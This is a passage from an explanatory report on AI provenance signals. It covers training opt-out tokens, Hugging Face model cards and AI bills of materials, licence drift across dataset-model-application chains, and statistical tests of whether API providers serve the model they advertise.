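```

In this scheme, "ai-input" covers feeding a page to a model to answer a question. According to Cardillo's draft, millions of domains use the scheme. Cloudflare manages robots.txt for many of its customers, so that figure doesn't represent millions of separate decisions. It also doesn't show how many AI developers read the line. A version submitted to the working group, IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), expired in April 2026.

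The two schemes look similar enough to cause mistakes. A site owner who copied "ai-train=no" into a Content-Usage line would express no preference, because the AIPREF form is "train-ai=n".

### The shared training token

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted another design to the group. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. A site writes an ordinary group of rules and addresses it to a policy token:

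```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

In this group, Disallow expresses a preference against training and Allow a preference for it. The longest matching rule takes priority, as usual. The Gazette has refused training on everything except its press pages, but it has not asked any crawler not to visit its site. As Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, a training crawler can respect the group and still request every page.

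The design suits existing software because every robots.txt parser can already read a name followed by Allow and Disallow rules. A crawler that does not recognise the token skips the group, as it would skip rules for another company's bot. By contrast, Sasson notes that Google's parser discards lines it does not recognise, so it would ignore a Content-Usage line until Google updated it. The token begins with two underscores because some parsers match names loosely and the unusual prefix makes an accidental match unlikely, according to *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026).

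A group addressed to the asterisk does not count as a statement about training. The owners of existing files wrote those rules about fetching, and applying them to training could work against the owners. For example, the Gazette's asterisk group bars only /drafts/, so if it counted, the newspaper might appear to have agreed to training on everything else.

A site whose robots.txt bars all crawlers from all pages has therefore expressed no preference about training. Crawlers that obey the file still won't fetch anything, so the missing preference matters mainly when a developer gets the pages some other way. Kelley told the group's mailing list that no robots.txt file published so far states a preference about training, because none could have used the token.

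The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, which receives over 1,000 individual drafts a year. The group could adopt it, merge it into the attachment draft or leave it to expire in May 2027. Cooper thinks this may not matter much if the largest AI companies support the token and site owners start using it.

### What the companies have promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day Kelley submitted the draft. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) quotes statements from all four companies. Microsoft will honour the token from 1 February 2027. Google announced a 2027 start, and its crawler documentation specifies early 2027. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI says it aims to start "in the coming months" and promises to keep respecting its existing crawler controls. Kelley wrote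 that Anthropic had begun implementing support, but gave no date. Abu-Fadel reported that Meta has made no commitment, though a spokesperson wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

The same three lines will have different effects at different companies. If a site refuses training through the token and its robots.txt does not mention Google-Extended, Google will treat Google-Extended as disallowed too. That also removes the site from grounding in the Gemini app, where the model draws on web pages as it answers. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* notes that a company's own token can take precedence, so a site can avoid this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended. But Google-Extended controls both training and grounding, so the site would apparently be allowing training again. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse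 one and keep the other.

Microsoft will let site owners set a grounding preference for each page. One option keeps a page available to Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, but withholds it from the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. Refusing either use does not change a page's place in ordinary Bing results.

Microsoft is also retiring NoArchive and NoCache, two page tags that it has accepted as AI opt-outs since 2023. Abu-Fadel gives the date as 1 February 2027. Sasson, Rijo and Kessler give 1 March, as does the timetable in Schwartz's *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (2026). Abu-Fadel seems to have confused the retirement date with the day the new preferences start. From 15 December 2026, sites that still use the old tags can use Bing Webmaster Tools to record a grounding preference that lasts until 30 September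 2027.

Site owners who convert their pages gradually could lose protection. Once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags everywhere on that site. If the Gazette updated its news pages first, Microsoft would ignore the NoArchive tags still on its archive pages.

### Objections to the token

Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a publishers' coalition that works on standards, told the trade publication Digiday that it was "the antithesis" of the standards process for companies to back a draft before the IETF had reviewed it. This seems only half right, because the IETF has long preferred designs already tried in working software, so early implementation isn't improper in itself. But when four companies of this size adopt one person's draft within a day, the IETF has less freedom to choose something else.

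Springer also objected that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. Under the draft, silence means only that the site has expressed no preference, but Springer has a point in practice, because a developer that believes it needs no permission will train on the page. OpenAI seems very unlikely to treat silence as a refusal. On the day it announced its support for the token, it also published a post entitled "Fair use benefits everyone", referring to the US legal doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

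Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for independent publishers, called the token "window dressing". The four companies have not promised to stop buying data from outside scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl, so they could still obtain a page that way. Bannister nevertheless thought the token was worth having as one more control.

Another complaint is that the token covers only training. It has no equivalent for retrieval, where a system fetches a page to answer a question, and some licensing deals between publishers and AI companies now depend heavily on retrieval. Cooper adds that Google and Microsoft run almost all web search and could have supported a simple way to allow search while refusing training, using the group's own definition. Microsoft's grounding preference answers part of this complaint for Microsoft's products. Abu-Fadel's account includes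 no reply from the companies to Springer or Bannister.

### When the signals disagree

Suppose that by late 2027 the companies have kept their promises and the Gazette is using three signals. Its web editor has added the shared token to robots.txt. Its sales department, hoping to attract AI companies, has published Cardillo's version of ai.txt. A programmer has added the AIPREF header but written it in Cloudflare's style. The relevant lines are:

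```
In robots.txt:
  User-agent: *
  Disallow: /drafts/

  User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
  Disallow: /

In /.well-known/ai.txt:
  Training: allow
  Training-License: CC-BY-4.0

In the HTTP header sent with /news/flood.html:
  Content-Usage: train-ai=no
```

Each consumer reaches its own conclusion about training on the flood story:

| Consumer | What it reads | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| An older crawler that knows only the robots.txt standard | The asterisk group | It may fetch the page; no preference about training |
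| OpenAI or Anthropic | The token group | It may fetch the page but should not train on it |
| Google | The token group | No training, and no grounding in the Gemini app |
| Software for Cardillo's ai.txt | /.well-known/ai.txt | It may train under a licence that requires credit |
| Software for Spawning's ai.txt | /ai.txt, which does not exist | No preference |
| Software for the AIPREF header | The header | Unknown, because "no" is not a valid value |

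Cardillo's draft leaves such conflicts for AIPREF to resolve. Keller and Thomson propose treating a use as disallowed if any statement disallows it, unless the consumer has another way to resolve the conflict. A developer that read all three signals and followed this rule would leave the flood story out of training. The rule protects a publisher that has made a mistake, but it would also defeat the sales department's plan.

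Microsoft has chosen a different rule and lets its own page-level settings override robots.txt. If the Gazette used Microsoft's setting to allow training on the flood story, Microsoft could train on it despite the refusal in robots.txt. Both rules are reasonable. Microsoft's rule lets a site make exceptions, but a wrong setting in one page template could undo a site-wide refusal.

A contract can also override a signal. Keller and Thomson give the example of an agreement that explicitly permits a use the site has refused. Such permission can be part of a company's standard terms. Technical SEO News reported in October that Meta's new commercial terms allow it to crawl, and train AI on, the websites of businesses that use its products.

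None of the lines in the example shows who had the right to decide. A preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server. If a freelance photographer took the picture beside the flood story and kept the copyright, the Gazette's sales department may have offered something it didn't own.

### What an outsider could check

As with Google-Extended, a site's server log cannot show whether a company respects the shared token, but it can show whether a crawler requested robots.txt after the Gazette added the token and before the crawler next fetched an article. If the crawler didn't, the company probably didn't know about the preference, although another of its crawlers could have passed on a copy of the file.

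A publisher could plant text and look for traces of it in the finished model. Suppose the Gazette invents 1,000 nonsense sentences, picks one at random and publishes it on many pages covered by the opt-out, keeping the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the Gazette measures the probability the model assigns to each sentence. If the model wasn't trained on the published sentence, that sentence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so a first place would be good evidence that the model was trained on it.

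The sentence must first appear after the opt-out, since the developer could have legitimately collected it before then. The Gazette also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and has to switch off any web search. A lower rank would not show that the developer honored the opt-out, since models retain little of most pages they train on.

Bannister's objection also applies to this test, because the sentence might have come from Common Crawl or a commercial scraper. The Gazette could check each crawler's identity, serve each one a different sentence, and see which sentence the model recognises. If the model recognised the one served to Common Crawl's CCBot, the Gazette would know that the sentence came through Common Crawl. It might still be unable to show that a company broke a promise, because the companies have not promised to avoid that archive.

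Public training datasets are much easier to check. FineWeb lists the address and crawl date of each page, so a publisher can search for its own domain and compare the dates with old copies of its robots.txt. An auditor could do the same for a private dataset if the developer kept those details and opened its records. The auditor would also have to look for copies of the publisher's pages at other addresses.

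A section of AIPREF's vocabulary draft would give outsiders slightly more information. It would require a developer that distributes a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training data, or to state which uses are consistent with them. The group has not decided whether to keep that section. The developer's statement would be a factual declaration, so checking it would require access to the same training records.

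## Structured model cards, parts lists and licence labels on Hugging Face

Outsiders rarely see a developer's training records, but many developers publish a short summary of them. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, hosts nearly three million. A model's page there can list its training datasets, its licence, the model it was based on and its test scores. These are all factual declarations, and the uploader usually writes them.

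### From a document to data fields

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in 2018 as a short document explaining what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. On Hugging Face the card is a text file, README.md, in the model's repository, the folder that also holds its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Most of the card is prose for people. At the top, between two lines of dashes, developers can add a metadata block for software. If Fenwick Labs, the invented developer from the first section, put its translation model on the site, the block might look like this:

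```yaml
---
license: apache-2.0
language:
  - en
  - fr
base_model: oakmere/babel-base
datasets:
  - oakmere/parallel-news
pipeline_tag: translation
---
```

The block is in YAML, a plain-text format that uses line breaks and indentation where JSON uses braces. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site uses the fields to display the licence, link to the dataset's page and list Fenwick's model among those derived from babel-base. If Fenwick doesn't state how the two models are related, the site works it out, for example whether Fenwick trained babel-base further or only compressed it. A developer with a custom licence writes "other" in the licence field and adds a name and a link.

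The site's editor suggests valid values for many fields. The documentation describes no check on whether Fenwick really trained its model on parallel-news.

Test scores used to go in the same block. In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced separate score files, which it collects into leaderboards on the pages of well-known tests, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, anyone can propose a score for anyone else's model, and it appears with the label "community". A score gets the label "verified" if the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a standard testing program. Developers can remove a community score they dispute, so they can also remove an accurate one that looks bad.

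The "community" label shows who submitted a score, who may not be the person who ran the test. In *Add community evaluation results for SWE-BENCH_VERIFIED*, a Hugging Face staff member, nielsr, used an automated request to copy a model's scores on a coding test from its own card into the new format. The request described the scores as "community-provided", so a reader could easily mistake the developer's own figures for an outside check.

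### Who reads the metadata

Most people encounter the metadata through Hugging Face's search filters. Someone looking for a French translation model with a permissive licence selects three filters, and the site matches them against the metadata developers have entered. A model with an empty licence field won't appear, even if its developer meant to allow permissive use.

Company software reads the same fields. Chariot, an AI platform from Striveworks, checks an imported model's licence label against a catalogue of known licences. Sidhpurwala and colleagues list procurement, legal and governance staff among the people who need to know where a model's data came from and whether they may use it. Auditors and researchers download the metadata in bulk, which is how most of the studies below began.

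### Turning a card into a parts list

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) puts these facts into a format that security software can already handle. Many companies keep lists of the components in their software so they can look up which products contain a flawed one. An AIBOM adds models and datasets to the list. If a publisher forced a dataset offline, a company could search its AIBOMs for every model trained on it.

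There are two main formats. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and is also an international standard, ECMA-424, as OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* (2026) notes. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. OWASP also offers a free program that makes a CycloneDX file for any public model on Hugging Face. A user enters the model's name, and the program fetches the metadata block, the card's prose, the configuration files and any links, then copies what it recognises into the matching fields. For Fenwick's model, the main part of a CycloneDX file could read:

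```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "fenwick-translate",
  "version": "2.1",
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{ "type": "dataset", "name": "oakmere/parallel-news" }]
    }
  }
}
```

Converting the model card to an AIBOM changes the format but adds no evidence for the card's claims. If Fenwick named the wrong dataset in its card, the AIBOM will contain the same error, even though it looks more official.

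In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum elements for an AIBOM, which TechInformed lists under seven headings: the AIBOM itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on software parts lists until 2025, liked many of the headings but found many "hard to measure or even hard to define".

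### How much the cards and parts lists contain

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) has the broadest count of model cards. The researchers collected the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and downloaded every card they could find. They found cards for 67% of the models. Half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Cards for adapted models tended to be shorter than those for the original models and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

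Popular models are better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, 85% had an explicit licence, and 75% had some safety information. Safety information was identified by keyword, so a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" could count. Within these 500, models with more downloads did not have fuller documentation. Documentation depended much more on the developer, and Meta and Google wrote more about safety than Alibaba's Qwen team.

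The most detailed measurement is by Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They started with 2.9 million models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's generator on each. Then they counted how many of the resulting AIBOMs had something in each field:

| Field | Share of AIBOMs |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
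| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, test metrics and four other model-card fields | 0% |

The zeros are suspicious, because explaining what a model is for was a main purpose of model cards from the start, and it would be very strange if none of the 97,940 models had a card that did so. A separate study, *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026), closely examined 48 cards written by people. All 48 described intended uses, and 41 gave performance measures. Those cards were unusually long, so they can't show how common such information is. But they came from the thousand most popular models on the site, and many of them should also be in the larger sample, so the generator evidently missed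 information that was there.

Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. These rules probably also explain the 0.2% for descriptions, because nearly every AIBOM had a description field and almost all of them contained placeholder text. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) listed better extraction among the project's current work. The low figures for limitations and safety may also be too low, since developers usually describe these in prose. The licence and dataset figures are more dependable because each has its own place in the metadata block.

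The generator also gives each AIBOM a completeness score out of 100. It multiplies the share of fields present in each of five categories by that category's weight, adds the results and deducts a penalty if important fields are missing. The average AIBOM scored all 20 points for required fields, 8 of 20 for metadata, 16.4 of 20 for basic facts about the model, 5.9 of 30 for model-card information and 6.8 of 10 for links. These add up to about 57, and penalties reduced the average to 54.3. The generator itself supplies the required fields, such as the format's name and a serial number, so even a model with no documentation starts with 20 points.

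### How a licence condition disappears

A licence field can be complete and still leave out conditions set by the people whose data went into the model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) call this licence laundering in *Don't Trust the Label*. One of their examples is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that programs use to search text by meaning. It has an Apache-2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, including in closed commercial products. Of the 21 training datasets listed on its card, nine have no declared licence, so by default their creators keep all rights. Three have share-alike licences, which require anyone who publishes a derived work to release it under the same terms.

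Suppose the Gazette, the invented newspaper from earlier sections, uses MiniLM in a search tool for its archive. The chain of licences starts with one of the three share-alike datasets. MiniLM's developers trained on it but released the model under Apache-2.0, a label that doesn't include the share-alike condition. The Gazette's programmer runs a compliance check, which finds "apache-2.0" on the approved list. The newspaper then publishes its tool on GitHub, a site for sharing code, under the equally permissive MIT licence. People who download the tool see the MIT licence, and if they check the model inside it, they see Apache-2.0. To find the share-alike condition, they would have to open MiniLM's card, follow the links to its datasets and read each licence.

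Jewitt and colleagues linked datasets to models through the metadata on Hugging Face, searched GitHub for applications that load those models, and recorded the licence label at each step. Of the 232,270 chains they found, 62% included at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. When the dataset had no declared licence, the linked model had one in 89% of cases.

In another 87,639 chains, all three items had a licence. Share-alike terms reached the application in 739 of the 15,678 chains that began with them, or 4.7%. Permissive terms reached it in 95.1%. Some AI licences forbid particular uses, such as surveillance, and these restrictions lasted longer at first. Models kept 56% of them from their datasets, but applications kept only 4.2% of those from their models. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on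 it had dropped the label.

Most people who publish models and applications choose a permissive licence, so a chain that starts with one will usually end with one even if nobody looked at the dataset. The contrast between 4.7% and 95.1% therefore doesn't show that developers respect permissive licences more. An earlier audit by some of the same researchers found that over 96% of items with permissive labels lacked the full licence text that those licences require.

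The word "laundering" also suggests a clearer legal wrong than the study can establish. The researchers say that they compared labels, and a missing label doesn't necessarily mean that anyone broke an obligation. Share-alike terms apply to derived works, and it is legally unsettled whether a model is a derived work of its training data. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a US court held in 2025 that training on books was fair use, although acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. If other courts take the same view, MiniLM's developers may have had no share-alike condition to pass on.

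A different objection applies to the step from model to application. A GitHub licence arguably covers only the code in its repository, and the model's own terms still apply to anyone who runs it. The Gazette's MIT label could then be correct for its code and still mislead people about the whole tool. In a real case, the application ai-gradio has no declared licence and uses SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, whose developer forbids commercial use. A company that wanted to build a product on ai-gradio would not learn of this restriction from ai-gradio's label.

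The study could include only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models that declare their training datasets. Developers who declare their data may be more or less careful about licences than those who don't. The researchers also counted "other" as no licence, but Hugging Face tells developers with custom licences to enter "other", so the 62% figure is probably somewhat too high. Popular models also count many times. MiniLM, with 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, could account for up to 34,776 chains, about 15% of the total.

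The general pattern still seems sound, because Laufer and colleagues also found it using a different method. They compared models with the models they were built from, ignoring datasets and applications, and saw licences drift from restrictive to permissive, sometimes against the original licence's terms.

A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model has a licence but its dataset does not. These datasets include ImageNet-1K, The Pile and BookCorpus, and well over a thousand applications depend on each of those three. Clear licence labels on a few dozen such datasets would therefore help more than a campaign aimed at millions of developers, though the datasets' maintainers may not hold the rights they would need to grant.

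### New weights under an old card

A card can also become false without anyone editing it. Suppose Fenwick retrains its translation model in June and uploads the new weights, but leaves the card as it was in March. The card still describes the old model. A new_version field can direct visitors to a newer model, but only if the developer has put that model in a separate repository and filled in the field.

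Hugging Face stores each repository with Git, a system that keeps every past state of a set of files and gives each state its own hash. The publishing firm from the first section could record the hash when it approved the model and always download that state, so that it got the same weights and card each time. But the hash can't show that the card describes those weights. Fenwick's June state, for example, contains new weights and an old card. To show which weights it describes, the card would need to include the hash of the weights file.

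Test scores have the same gap. Hugging Face lets people record the date of a result and the exact version of the test, but the format has no field for the version of the model. If Fenwick's score of 0.87 dates from March, a reader in December can't tell from the score file which weights produced it. Even the "verified" label doesn't settle this unless the evaluation logs identify the weights.

An AIBOM is another copy of a model's details that can go out of date. If a company generates one in March and downloads an updated version of the model in June, its parts list describes a model it no longer runs. CycloneDX lets the list include a hash for each component, so a careful company could detect the mismatch.

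### Records made during training

One proposed fix is to have the training software write the record. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which produces a signed AIBOM while a model trains, listing the datasets, the software environment and hashes of the files. Each training run produces its own AIBOM, so it refers to particular weights from the start and nobody has to remember to update it.

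This would fix most of the staleness problem for new models, but it can't help with the millions already on Hugging Face. It also captures only what the training software can detect, such as which files it read. It can't record whether the developer had permission to use those files, or which uses of the model would be unwise. A dishonest developer could also tamper with the recording software, a risk that model signing and secure hardware partly address.

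### Cards written by language models

If an existing model has no card, a language model could write one from the model's other files. Toma and colleagues tested this on the 48 models whose cards they had examined. They removed the original cards, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any related papers, and asked for a new card with a source for every statement.

They then had two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each section against the files it cited. GPT-5 decided when they disagreed. By this test, 26 of the 48 cards, or 54%, were entirely correct. The other 22 had between one and three faulty sections each, out of 34. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were claims with no support in the files. For instance, Gemini inferred from one model's name that it specialised in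 a particular language. In the remaining 17%, the checkers could not confirm the cited source.

These rates may be too favourable. Gemini was judging its own work, and the researchers did not check the jury's verdicts by hand. The jury also tested only whether a statement matched the files, and files can be wrong or out of date. For example, according to the new card for OpenAI's speech model whisper-large-v3, the model divides sound into 80 frequency bands, but its configuration file gives 128. The card's figure matched the Whisper paper, which describes earlier versions of the model.

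The empty sections matter more for compliance than the errors do. The licence section was empty in 14 of the original cards and 25 of the generated ones, and the training dataset section was empty in 3 of the original cards and 17 of the generated ones. A language model can describe a model's structure from its configuration file, but the developer chooses the licence, and if the developer recorded it only in the card, it won't be in the other files.

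*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on 2,541 cases in which they had to write a card for a model or dataset from its research paper alone, and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. A completeness score like OWASP's would favour fuller cards even if they were less faithful, because a field filled with a plausible invention still counts as complete.

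It is safer to have a language model rearrange a card that a person has already written. When Toma and colleagues tried this with the same 48 cards, the typical result kept 94% of the original information, but 10% of sections contained new or misread information. In 15 cards the software added to the list of intended users, and in the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat it added claims about safety practices. The sections on intended users and ethical considerations went wrong most often, but these made up only about a fifth of the faulty sections, so developers would need to check the whole card before publishing it.

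### Guessing missing fields from similar models

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, use statistics to fill gaps instead. Their method combines a model's tags on Hugging Face with the names, but not the values, of the settings in the configuration file that common software needs to load the model. The names are useful because developers who adapt a general text generator to sort documents into categories, for example, often delete settings that control how it writes and add one for the type of problem. The team trained classifiers to predict missing fields from such patterns, working with 317,133 models.

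The classifiers correctly identified a model's type 97.7% of the time and its task 91.3% of the time. Both are technical facts that leave traces in the files, so the method suits them well. The researchers also used the method to fill in missing licences and adaptation methods for 167,089 models. This more than doubled the number of chains of related models whose licences they could trace, from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of licence patterns with incompatible terms rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%.

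This result helps research on the whole site because it suggests that missing labels don't hide a much higher rate of conflict. Putting the guesses in the cards would be a mistake, because if a developer never granted a licence, by default nobody else may copy the model, even if every similar model is under Apache-2.0. A classifier can estimate which licence the developer would probably have chosen, but it can't grant one. The method also returns an answer for every model, whereas older methods left up to 16.6% of models blank. A platform could use it to suggest values while a developer uploads a model, so that the developer could confirm or correct them, as the team also proposes.

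### Complete cards that are false

All of these repairs are meant to fill fields or keep them current, but a completed card can still be wrong. For example, if Fenwick had trained on the test questions, even a "verified" run on Hugging Face's computers would produce an inflated score.

A correct field can mislead when the developer has put an important condition somewhere else. Qwen models make up 19% of the 500 that Chae and colleagues studied, and most of them have an Apache-2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what the models are used for. Alibaba's usage policy does, but the cards and licences don't mention it. The researchers argue that the Apache licence would often override such a policy anyway, but a company that wants to follow the policy still can't learn about it from the card.

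The dataset Books3 circulated under the MIT licence, a valid licence name that any compliance program would have accepted. It contained 196,640 books from a pirate library. The books' authors and publishers had given no permission, and the person who applied the label had no right to license them. Several companies trained models on Books3 and released them under their own licences, which gave users of those models even less reason to suspect a problem. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright holders, forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023. In July 2026 a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in the Bartz case, which concerned pirated books that the company had acquired and kept.

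## Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Anyone who downloads a model can hash its weights and run it. Many companies never receive the weights, because they rent a model through an API (application programming interface), sending text to a provider's server and getting text back. Suppose the publishing firm from the first section pays an invented hosting company, Larkhost, to run Fenwick's translation model. The firm's software sends the French word "maison" and the name of the model it wants, and Larkhost's server returns:

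```json
{
  "model": "fenwick-translate-2.1",
  "output": "house",
  "tokens_billed": 14
}
```

The "model" field is a factual declaration about what produced the output. It is very weakly tied to the model that actually ran, because Larkhost's software can copy the name from the firm's request whatever model is running. A signature would show only that Larkhost sent the response. In this section, "tokens" are the word fragments that language models read and write, not the names in robots.txt.

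### Why a provider might serve something else

Large models are expensive to run, and Larkhost earns the same fee if it runs a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this model substitution. A provider can swap in a smaller model or quantize the right one, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. It might also divert requests to another model when the right one is busy. Some changes aren't meant to save money, such as when a provider updates a model and keeps the old name.

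A single answer rarely reveals whether a service runs the model it names. Language models generate words partly at random, so the genuine model might translate "maison" as "house" one time and "home" the next, and a cheaper model could produce either. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models could name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or compression were right, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity usually made them do so. Exam scores also reveal little about compression. A compressed Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original.

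### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a statistical check of whether a service runs the model it names. The tester collects many answers from the service and many from a trusted copy of the model, usually the developer's published weights, and calculates whether one model could plausibly have produced both sets.

Suppose the firm downloads Fenwick's weights, asks for a translation of "maison" ten times, and then asks Larkhost ten times:

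| Source | "house" | "home" |
|---|---|---|
| Fenwick's weights | 8 | 2 |
| Larkhost | 2 | 8 |

The firm first measures how far apart the two sets are. Each set has ten answers, which make 45 pairs, and the two answers agree in 29 of those pairs, or 64.4%. Pairing each Fenwick answer with each Larkhost answer gives 100 pairs, of which 32 agree. Gao and colleagues' measure adds the two agreement rates within the sets and subtracts twice the rate between them, which gives 0.644 + 0.644 − 2 × 0.32, or about 0.65. If the two sources ran the same model, the result would usually be close to zero.

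To find out whether 0.65 could be luck, the firm pools all 20 answers and splits them at random into two groups of ten. If both sources run the same model, it doesn't matter which answer came from where, so every split is equally likely. Of the 184,756 possible splits, 4,252 (2.3%) produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

The firm has to decide in advance how small this percentage must be to raise an alarm. If it chooses 5%, it will flag Larkhost here, and it will wrongly accuse an honest provider at most 5% of the time. With only five answers from each source in the same proportions, 52 of 252 deals (21%) would produce a gap as large, and the firm could conclude nothing. A firm that tests 20 honest providers at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm, so it needs a stricter limit when it runs many tests.

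Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each an excerpt from Wikipedia that the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. They collected 250 answers from each source, an average of ten per prompt, and counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against compressed models and models whose text carried a hidden statistical watermark. It did much worse against the mildest compression, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. The test nearly always detected the substitution of one model for another, though its power was about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

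### The 2024 audit

In summer 2024 the team tested 31 commercial endpoints run by nine companies. Each endpoint was one company's service for one version of Meta's Llama. The team compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 endpoints. Because they had set the false alarm rate at 1%, they would have expected to flag fewer than one if all 31 had run Meta's weights at either precision.

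Every Perplexity endpoint failed. By the team's measure, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers were less varied than they should have been, which a different randomness setting might explain, so the failures don't prove that it had swapped the model. Together.ai, one of two providers that had disclosed changes of this kind, passed every test even though it said it used quantization, so a pass may not mean full precision. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai.

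### Audits since then

The worst results have come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which asks a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the answers from "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

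In four of the 11 cases, the match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale. That substitution probably wouldn't save money, so careless routing or a mistake by the tool seems likelier than fraud. The tool also accepted some endpoints that it perhaps should not have. It identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, but their versions answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, against 84% for Google's own service.

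OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers and discloses which one it uses, did far better in an October 2026 audit. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 requests, such as "Name a bird", four times each to 96 of OpenRouter's endpoints and compared the one-word answers with those of 94 known models. The audit cost $7.20 and matched 92 of the 96 endpoints to the model they advertised.

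One of the other four advertised Llama 4 Maverick, but it answered like Google's Gemma 4 and gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three attempts. The billed token counts were better evidence, because each model family splits text into tokens in its own way. For three test messages, the provider charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, which exactly match Gemma 4's counts. Maverick's counts are 15, 40 and 21. On the day of the audit, OpenRouter apparently sent this provider four of ten Maverick requests that left the choice of provider to OpenRouter. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the counts. Six days after Parikh reported the finding, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

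A second endpoint behaved like the right model with its reasoning switched off, and Parikh could not reach a conclusion about the remaining two. The method identifies the closest known model, so it is poorly suited to detecting compression. Another 18 endpoints matched the right model but differed measurably from other providers' versions of it.

Providers can update a model without notice, so tests need to be repeated. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that some services report for the model's most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the text. The team sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and watched for lasting shifts in the average probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, whose users might have expected the weights to stay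 the same. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply. A year of hourly checks costs about 14 cents per endpoint, but only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach reported probabilities.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

A model's name can also mislead when the developer itself runs the service. LMArena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *llama 4*, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The downloadable weights were from a different version.

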